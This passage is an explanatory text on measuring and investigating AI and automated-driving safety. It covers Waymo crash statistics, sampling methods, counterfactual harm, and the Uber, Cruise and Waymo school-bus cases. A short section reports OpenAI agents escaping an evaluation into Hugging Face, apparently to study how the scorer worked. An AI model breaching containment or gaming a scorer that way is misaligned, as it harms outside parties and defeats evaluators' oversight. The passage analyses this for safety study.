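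Deaths are also still too rare to show whether Waymo's fleet is safer than human drivers, and Waymo doesn't report them separately. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues) gives a US average of 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles in 2024. At that rate, human drivers would have about 3.3 deaths over the distance Waymo has driven. A fleet no safer than average would have at most one death over that distance about 16% of the time.

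Even this record would not be enough to show that the vans meet their target of at most one serious crash per 100 million km. Three serious crashes in 437 million km give an upper bound of about 1.8 per 100 million km.

Most of the remaining doubts concern the human baseline. Police never hear about many minor crashes, so Waymo raises the human injury rate, assuming that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The baseline also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so the comparison shows that Waymo's cars are safer than the present mix of drivers, but doesn't show that they are as safe as an attentive driver. The comparison also leaves out motorways and covers only cities that get little snow.

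Mismatched units can also distort comparisons between automated and human drivers. In 2022, American drivers had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A company that counts each of its vehicles in a crash should compare itself with the 3.3 figure. Using the 1.9 figure would overstate its fleet's danger relative to human drivers by a factor of about 1.7.

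Waymo's employees wrote both papers, so an outside check is valuable. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (Insurance Institute for Highway Safety [IIHS], 2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. The IIHS researchers had to judge which incidents an ordinary driver would have reported to the police, and kept only 22% of 736 crashes involving several companies. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of the crashes they kept, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The injury figure is very close to Waymo's own.

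The overall reduction ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than human drivers'. IIHS could not calculate rates for other companies because they don't publish their driverless mileage.

### Ways to need less driving

Testers can reduce the distance by simulating dangerous situations more often than they occur and correcting the result for this. Suppose that in one encounter in 1,000, a pedestrian runs out from behind a parked vehicle at night. The detector misses half of these people and nobody else, so its true miss rate is 0.05%. An ordinary simulation of 10,000 encounters would produce about five misses, with a standard error of 45% of the estimate.

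The engineers could instead make half of the simulated encounters dangerous ones. They would then see about 2,500 misses. Because the dangerous situation is 500 times as common in the simulation as on the road, each miss counts as 1/500 of a miss:

2,500 × (1/500) / 10,000 = 0.05%

The standard error falls to less than 2% of the estimate. An ordinary simulation would need more than 6 million encounters to match this. In general, each miss has a weight of f/g, where f is how often the situation occurs on the road and g is how often it occurs in the simulation.

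The method, called importance sampling, gives a precise estimate that can be wrong. If pedestrians run out in one encounter in 200, the true miss rate is 0.25%, five times the estimate of 0.05%. The estimate is also accurate only if the simulated camera fails in the same conditions as the real one. If nobody included people on electric scooters in the simulation, the risk to them counts as zero.

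Another saving comes from testing parts separately. Werling and colleagues give the example of a car that brakes if at least two of three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians. Starting with no preference for any miss rate, their estimates for the three sensors are 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. If the sensors fail independently, the probability that at least two fail together is

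p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 0.000011

To reach the same estimate by testing the whole system, the engineers would need about 100,000 encounters without a failure, which is 100 times as many.

That saving holds only if the sensors fail independently. If heavy rain hides a pedestrian from two sensors at the same time in one of every 10,000 encounters, the system fails about ten times as often as estimated. A test of 1,000 encounters has a 90% chance of including no such case and so missing the problem. Werling and colleagues present the example as a first analysis and examine dependence between sensors separately.

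Engineers can also count earlier evidence, using a Bayesian argument. They begin with a prior, which is a probability distribution for the miss rate before the test, and update it with the results. Suppose the previous version of the detector had no misses in 2,000 encounters, and the engineers count all of these towards the new version. After n further encounters without a miss, the probability that the miss rate exceeds 0.1% is about

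0.999^(2,000 + n)

The probability that the detector fails the target falls to 5% after about 1,000 new encounters instead of 3,000, but this relies on the engineers having been 86% sure of the new version before testing it. If they count only 500 of the old encounters, because retraining may have changed the detector's behaviour, they need 2,500 new ones to reach 5%. If the detector misses one of the 1,000 new pedestrians, the probability that it fails the target is about 20% instead of 5%.

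It is sensible to include evidence from simulation and earlier versions in the prior, because the assessor can then see how much each contributes. The assessor should also ask for the result under a sceptical prior. If the detector passes only under the engineers' preferred prior, the approval depends mainly on their confidence in the old evidence.

*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) reviewed proposals for reducing road tests of assisted and automated driving. Residual risk is the risk that remains after engineers have added safety measures. The review judged each proposal by whether the reduction in testing can be quantified, what could invalidate its conclusions, what steps are missing, and whether it works without access to the system's internal design. Several proposals were promising, but all had substantial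 shortcomings, and none could fully replace driving on real roads.

A less strict benchmark can also reduce the test distance needed. Betschinske and colleagues begin with an example from ISO 21448, in which an emergency braking system may brake without cause no more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. Suppose a country's drivers cover 500 billion km a year and have 100,000 such collisions, or one per 5 million km. The engineers would need 15 million km in which the system never brakes without cause. The vans brake without cause once per million km, so they would fail at five times the limit, even though only one of these events in 1,000 causes a serious crash. Limiting serious crashes instead would be less strict, but the engineers would then have to defend the one-in-1,000 figure.

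### Severity and what would have happened otherwise

Estimating harm from a rate of events requires deciding how severe each event is and what to compare the rate with. Severity matters because most counts consist mainly of minor events. In 41% of Waymo's reported crashes, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, no vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph.

The way engineers group severities can also mislead. If a new braking system turned ten serious injuries into ten deaths, a count of serious injuries alone would show an improvement. Waymo avoids this by using a category of "serious injury or worse".

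Two systems with identical outcomes can differ in the harm they cause. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) gives the example of a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both leave 80% of patients alive, but treatment 2 harms 10% of patients, because half of those it kills would have recovered untreated. Treatment 1 harms no one, since the patients who die would have died without it.

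Their definition compares what happened with what would have happened under a default action, such as giving no treatment. Let U be how well off the person is. The harm caused by action a, in context x and with outcome y, is

h = Σ P(y* | a, x, y) × max(0, U(default, x, y*) − U(a, x, y))

The sum covers every outcome y* that the default could have led to, and P is the probability of that outcome given what actually happened. Outcomes in which the person would have been no better off add nothing. Benefit has the same formula with the two values of U swapped. The expected benefit minus the expected harm equals the total improvement over the default, which is 0.3 − 0 = 0.3 for treatment 1 and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 for treatment 2.

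Suppose that without automatic braking, the vans' drivers would have ten serious collisions with pedestrians over some distance. System X prevents six of them and causes no new crashes. System Y prevents eight but causes two serious rear-end crashes through ghost braking. Both leave four serious crashes, so a crash count ranks them equally. But compared with having no system, only Y harms anyone, in the two crashes it causes.

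A missed pedestrian can count as harm too, even though the detector did nothing. If the driver stopped watching the road because the van usually brakes, and would otherwise have seen the pedestrian, then the pedestrian would have been better off without the system. An engineer who counts every miss as a failure to help would overlook these cases.

Estimating how often harm will occur requires a causal model, because nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. In the medical example, a trial of treatment 2 would show that 80% of treated and 50% of untreated patients survive. Based on those figures alone, the treatment could harm anywhere from 0% to 20% of patients. The estimate also depends on the default used for comparison. For example, a driving system may count as harming someone if the default is an attentive driver, but not if the default is a drunk one.

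Some philosophers reject this account of harm because it gives strange answers in certain cases. Richens and colleagues argue that a more careful causal analysis resolves those cases. An assessor can use the comparison without settling the dispute, but should report crashes that a system caused separately from those it failed to prevent, because people may reasonably accept more of the second kind.

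### What the arithmetic cannot cover

All these calculations assume that the system stays the same while the engineers collect data. Suppose the vans receive new software every three months. In that time, the fleet drives 5 million km and has 500 encounters. Even without a miss, the upper bound on that version's miss rate is 0.6%, six times the target. The engineers can combine data from different versions only if they assume that the new one is at least as good as the old ones. As the work on underspecification showed, retraining can change a model's behaviour without changing its test score.

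Waymo also combines the miles driven by all its software releases, because each release has too few to analyze separately. The combined data is a reasonable way to measure the service's effect so far, but it is weaker evidence about the next release. Waymo decides whether to release new software based on a separate safety case.

Failures across a fleet may also be correlated, because a faulty update can affect 500 vans on the same morning, whereas a tired driver endangers only the people near one vehicle. Suppose a faulty update arrives once every 20 years on average and causes 20 serious collisions before engineers withdraw it. If the fleet has no other serious collisions, the long-run average is one a year, or five per 100 million km. But the fleet has a 61% chance of going ten years without a faulty update, and the rule of three would then give an upper bound of 1.5 per 100 million km,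 less than a third of the true rate.

More driving helps little with this problem, because the number of independent trials is closer to the number of updates than to the number of encounters. Releasing each update to ten vans first would limit the damage from a fault and give the engineers time to notice it.

Finally, a statistic covers only the harms that somebody chose to count. Waymo's comparison omits crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car, because police records of human crashes also omit uninvolved vehicles. If a Waymo taxi stopped suddenly and two other cars swerved into each other, the comparison would leave out the crash. eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows* describes local protests after the company's cars killed animals. Waymo pointed to its low rate of injury crashes. That rate may well be correct, but its injury categories include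 only people.

A good safety statistic can miss harm from a misspecified goal in the same way. Suppose the warehouse robot is rewarded for deliveries and penalised for contact with people, and the safety report counts only those contacts. After 3,000 shifts without a contact, the engineers can be confident that the robot touches someone in fewer than one shift in 1,000. But the robot may have learned to leave boxes in front of a fire exit because it saves time. Neither the reward nor the report covers blocked exits, so another 3,000 shifts without a contact would only tighten the bound on the contact rate.

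Before anyone collects data, the assessor should mark the harms in the hazard analysis that the chosen statistic would record. Each unmarked harm needs its own measure, such as a daily check that the fire exits are clear.

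## Deciding which failure caused an accident

After an accident, an investigator has to work out what to repair. Perhaps somebody wrote a bad rule, or the system failed to follow a good one, or the company had switched off the device that would have caught the mistake. Four questions help to tell these causes apart.

| Question | What the answer suggests |
|---|---|
| Was the behaviour acceptable under the written requirements? | If so, the requirements left something out |
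| Would a perfect optimiser of the specified objective have done the same? | If so, suspect the objective. If not, suspect a performance failure |
| Had the system behaved correctly in similar conditions? | If so, look for what was different this time. If it had failed before, find out who knew |
| Which safeguard should have stopped it? | The safeguard was absent, switched off or too weak |

The second question applies the acceptable-set test to a single event. Most vehicles combine learned models with hand-written rules, so the investigator should also ask whether following the rules perfectly would have led to the same behaviour.

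Replaying the event with one part corrected at a time often gives the best evidence. Suppose the warehouse robot knocks a worker over. The engineers simulate the trip 100 times using the robot's own estimate of the worker's position, and the robot hits him 90 times. When they supply his true position, it hits him 4 times, so the main fault was in perception. If it had still hit him 85 times, they would check the reward, and then whether training had failed to find a better policy.

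We can't use replays to divide the blame between faults. If a working bumper sensor would also have cut the 90 hits to 2, then correcting the position removes 96% of the hits and repairing the sensor removes 98%. These add up to more than 100% because an accident can have several faults, and repairing any one of them would have prevented it.

### Uber's test vehicle in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber employed a safety driver at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board, a US agency that investigates accidents without assigning blame, examined the vehicle's data. This account comes from the agency's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

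| Seconds before impact | What the system did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected the woman and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | Reclassified her as an unknown, stationary object |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Alternated between "vehicle" and "unknown" |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle, first stationary and then moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Returned to "unknown" and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Classified her as a bicycle in the car's path, and held off braking for one second |
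| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0 | Hit her at 39 mph |

The system never classified her as a pedestrian, which is a performance failure. Two design rules made this failure much more dangerous. One discarded an object's past positions whenever its classification changed, so the system repeatedly lost the evidence that she was crossing the road. The other assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, so the system had to rely on their movement to predict that they would cross, and it could do this only while it kept classifying them as pedestrians. Software that followed both rules perfectly would still have been prone to missing that she was crossing.

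A third rule limited emergency braking. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³, the software waited a second to check the hazard and give the driver time to take over. It didn't alert her when that second began. If it then still couldn't prevent the collision within those limits, it slowed the car gently instead of braking as hard as it could to make the impact less severe. Uber told investigators that it introduced the delay because it was worried about false alarms.

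The one-second delay is the most shocking detail, but a rough calculation suggests that it mattered less than the prediction rules. When the delay began, the car was about 22 m from the woman and travelling at 43 mph. Immediate braking within Uber's limits would have lowered the impact speed only from 39 mph to about 35 mph. If the software had instead predicted her crossing 2.6 seconds before impact, the car could have stopped about 8 m short of her within the same limits. (Both figures ignore any lag in the brakes.)

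Uber had good reason to expect people to cross there. Its fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, its safety drivers reported meeting pedestrians away from crosswalks, and the company trained them for this. Uber knew about the hazard, but its software requirements did not adequately cover it.

Several safeguards could still have prevented the death. One was Volvo's own emergency braking, which Uber had disabled whenever the experimental system was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, its system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

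The driver was another safeguard. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond. Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one about five months earlier. It had cameras facing the drivers but rarely reviewed the video, even though its checks between April 2017 and February 2018 had caught 18 drivers breaking the phone policy.

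The NTSB named the driver's inattention as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and lack of measures against automation complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. Its other contributing factors were the pedestrian's decision to cross outside a crosswalk and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

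### Cruise's taxi in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The taxi hit her, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet (6 m). She survived with severe injuries.

Cruise commissioned reports from a law firm, Quinn Emanuel, and an engineering consultancy, Exponent. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined their timelines and added a safety analysis, which was outside the scope of both reports. Smith (2024) points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients included both Cruise and GM, and that its report does not cover GM's internal discussions. The measured speeds and times are probably more reliable than the reports' judgements about what Cruise could reasonably have done.

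The taxi's first questionable action came before anybody was hurt. It accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph during the 2.6 seconds the woman took to cross its lane on a crosswalk. A learned model had predicted that she would be out of the way in time, and she was. Koopman argues that accelerating towards her was still inconsistent with California's rules for drivers approaching a crosswalk. If so, the fault was in how the taxi was designed to use the prediction, and a more accurate model would not have helped. Other Cruise vehicles may have had the same problem. NHTSA investigated whether the company's vehicles were cautious enough around pedestrians, after two reports of crashes and two public reports of vehicles encroaching on people in crosswalks.

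The woman then stopped in the next lane, in front of the other car. The taxi's software predicted paths for her and the car that were consistent with a collision, but did not consider that they might collide. This looks like a gap in the specification, similar to the missing provision for hidden pedestrians in the hazard analysis by Nolte and colleagues. Cruise staff described tracking a pedestrian through such an impact as "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". That is a poor reason to leave it out, because a taxi in city traffic will regularly meet dangers caused by other people.

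After the first impact, the taxi's perception failed. It lost track of the woman two seconds before hitting her, and from then on detected her only intermittently. She entered its lane about 6.6 m ahead, 0.78 seconds before it hit her. Exponent found that immediate braking would have avoided any contact, but the taxi sped up slightly and did not send a braking command for another half second. It hit her at 18.6 mph.

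The dragging had a different cause. In a recall filing, Cruise explained that its vehicles decided whether to pull over or stay put after a collision based partly on the impact's location and apparent severity. The taxi misclassified the collision as a side impact. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, Exponent also blamed the taxi's errors in locating the woman and itself. With correct information, the same system might have stayed put, so these were performance failures.

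The taxi began to move again about a twentieth of a second after stopping, before Cruise's remote staff had connected to it. Koopman argues that it should have stayed stopped until they approved moving, because it had recent evidence that a pedestrian had been hit and that it had then lost track of her. He also notes that a side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout. The taxi stopped again only because its software detected abnormal wheel slip. Otherwise, it might have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

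Exponent found no hardware or software fault. An investigator who asked only whether anything had broken would have found nothing to repair.

### Waymo's taxis and stopped school buses

Waymo's much lower rate of injury crashes does not rule out dangerous behavior that has not yet injured anyone. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after a Waymo taxi in Atlanta drove around a school bus that had stopped to let children off. Waymo recalled its software that December, and the National Transportation Safety Board opened its own investigation in January 2026. School officials in Austin reported that Waymo taxis kept illegally passing stopped school buses after a software update meant to prevent it.

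The first of the four questions is easy to answer here, because the law requires drivers to stop. The second is harder, because the number of violations doesn't show which fault caused them. A taxi might fail to detect the flashing lights, or detect them but apply a rule that lets it go after a brief stop. It might also request help from a remote worker and get the wrong answer. The engineers could replay each case with the bus and its lights correctly labelled. If the taxi then waited, they would improve its perception, and if it still went, they would change the rule.

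A failed repair suggests that the update addressed the wrong fault, or only one of several, and that the tests before its release did not include the cases that still failed.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

During a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI did not intend the break-in, so it counts as accidental harm even though the agents acted purposefully.

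Containment clearly failed, because the agents reached an outside company. The objective may be at fault too. Suppose the agents were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked, not to steal the answers. A perfect optimiser of the score might well do the same, because knowing how a scorer works can help an agent score higher without getting better at the task. But an evaluation doesn't necessarily train the agents it scores, so the investigator would also need to know whether earlier training had rewarded similar behaviour, or whether the agents had generalised badly from sound rewards.

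It is less clear whether a constraint failed. If OpenAI told the agents which systems they could use, the agents broke an explicit limit. If it relied on isolation alone, the limit may never have been part of their task. In either case, stronger isolation would make another escape harder but would not remove whatever incentive the agents had to study the scorer.

### Six mechanisms in 200 incidents

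Individual accidents can't show how common each kind of fault is. In an October 2025 study for CSET, Hoffmann looked for patterns in more than 200 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near misses. She identified six mechanisms of harm. Three are intentional, namely harm by design, misuse and attacks. The unintentional ones are AI failures, failures of human oversight, and integration harm, in which a system works as intended but harms people because of where or how an organisation uses it.

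She then checked the six mechanisms on 200 incidents chosen at random from the database. AI failures contributed to 89 of them. Another 48 involved either harm by design or misuse, but the available information did not show which. The counts for all the mechanisms add up to more than 200 because one incident can involve several.

The figure of 89 is not a count of performance failures, because Hoffmann defines AI failures broadly enough to include biased output. Amazon's recruitment tool would probably qualify, although its objective was misspecified. Because of sampling error, the share of AI failures in the whole database could easily be as low as 38% or as high as 51%.

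Two of Hoffmann's cases show why an investigator has to look inside a system. In one, Starbucks used an algorithm to schedule staff based on predicted demand at each store. The algorithm worked as designed and prioritised the company's costs, but workers got their schedules at short notice and their weekly hours varied greatly. Even perfect optimisation of the same objective would not have helped them. This is integration harm in Hoffmann's scheme and an incompatible goal in the terms used here.

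In Arkansas, an algorithm set the number of hours of home care that disabled people received under Medicaid, a public health insurance programme. Many people lost hours even though their health had not changed. The algorithm mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy, and its calculations were wrong for more than 19% of the people in the programme. The software failed to do what its designers intended. Neither the state agency nor the vendor found the errors until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software.

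The two systems would have looked much the same to the people affected, who saw a computer change the hours they depended on. Correcting the code could fix Arkansas's errors, but would not settle whether the intended allocation was generous enough. To fix its problem, Starbucks would have had to accept higher costs or less flexible staffing.

Hoffmann warns against using the database to measure how often each harm occurs. The database depends on journalists, who favour striking incidents and subjects already under debate, so integration harm is probably underrepresented. Suppose journalists report one in 10 injuries from driver-assistance systems, but only one in 100 cases of unfair scheduling. A database with 50 injury reports and 5 scheduling reports would then reflect 500 cases of each. The database also misses harms that don't occur as separate incidents, such as students learning less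 because they rely too much on AI.

The same problem affects trends. Booth (2026) reports in *TIME* that incidents in the database rose 50% year-over-year from 2022 to 2024, and the first ten months of 2025 surpassed the total for 2024. Systems may have become more dangerous, but the rise could also come from wider use or more press attention. Nobody can calculate a rate of harm from these reports without knowing how much people used the systems.

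### Whether technical causes hide organisational choices

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) argue that a technical classification misses much of why accidents happen. They compared three problems from Amodei and colleagues' list with real cases. In the case of the Uber crash, the company could already supervise its drivers through the cameras in its cars, but managers rarely did so. The crash was therefore not simply a failure to plan for an inattentive driver, as it first appears.

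Raji and Dobbe overstate one detail when they say that the official cause was Uber's inadequate safety culture. The NTSB gave the driver's inattention as the probable cause and treated the safety culture as the source of several contributing factors. This weakens their argument only slightly, because the investigation focused on the company's safety culture.

Raji and Dobbe also discuss a version of IBM's Watson that a cancer centre in Houston hoped would recommend treatments. The centre spent $62 million on it over five years. Because of privacy laws, the system learned from medical guidelines and published studies instead of patients' records, and its advice was often too general to be useful. An engineer might call these sources a poor proxy for clinical experience. Raji and Dobbe also ask whether machine learning suited the task, and point out that IBM had more success with genetic data,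 which is more structured and consistent.

They also object to judging accidents against the designer's intentions, because the designer may be content with a result that hurts somebody else. The category of incompatible goals partly addresses this objection, but only if the investigator asks the people affected what they consider acceptable. For example, an investigator who checked only Starbucks's own requirements would not have found the problem with its schedules.

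The criticism is strongest for safeguards. Uber moved to one driver per car partly so that it could test more cars, and it had no manager whose only job was to assess the risks of testing on public roads. Neither choice is a misspecified goal or a performance failure of the learned system. If a report listed only those two kinds of fault, engineers would improve the software, but the company could make the same choices again. The report would also omit what Cruise did after its crash. According to Cruise, one reason California's regulator gave for suspending the company's driverless permits was that it had failed to disclose the dragging at a meeting the next morning.

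But Raji and Dobbe go too far when they conclude that the reported causes of many of these cases are "hardly ever" technological malfunctions. They discuss only a few cases, which they chose to match problems on an existing list. AI failures contributed to 89 of the 200 incidents in Hoffmann's sample, although organisational failures may also have contributed to many of those 89.

An engineer also can't work out what to change in the software from a diagnosis of poor safety culture. After the Tempe crash, Uber created a safety department and put a second person back in each car. The department could have demanded software changes, but someone still had to identify them. Uber changed the software to allow for people crossing away from crosswalks, keep an object's past positions when its classification changed, and brake without the one-second delay. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the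 new software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the collision.

The two-way division is therefore useful for choosing technical repairs, as long as the investigator also asks who made each decision, what they knew, and what they gained from it. For example, Uber's braking delay was a technical response to false alarms, but the company had also chosen to test at up to 45 mph, where unnecessary hard braking is more dangerous. When it resumed testing at no more than 25 mph, it reported that removing the delay had not increased false alarms.
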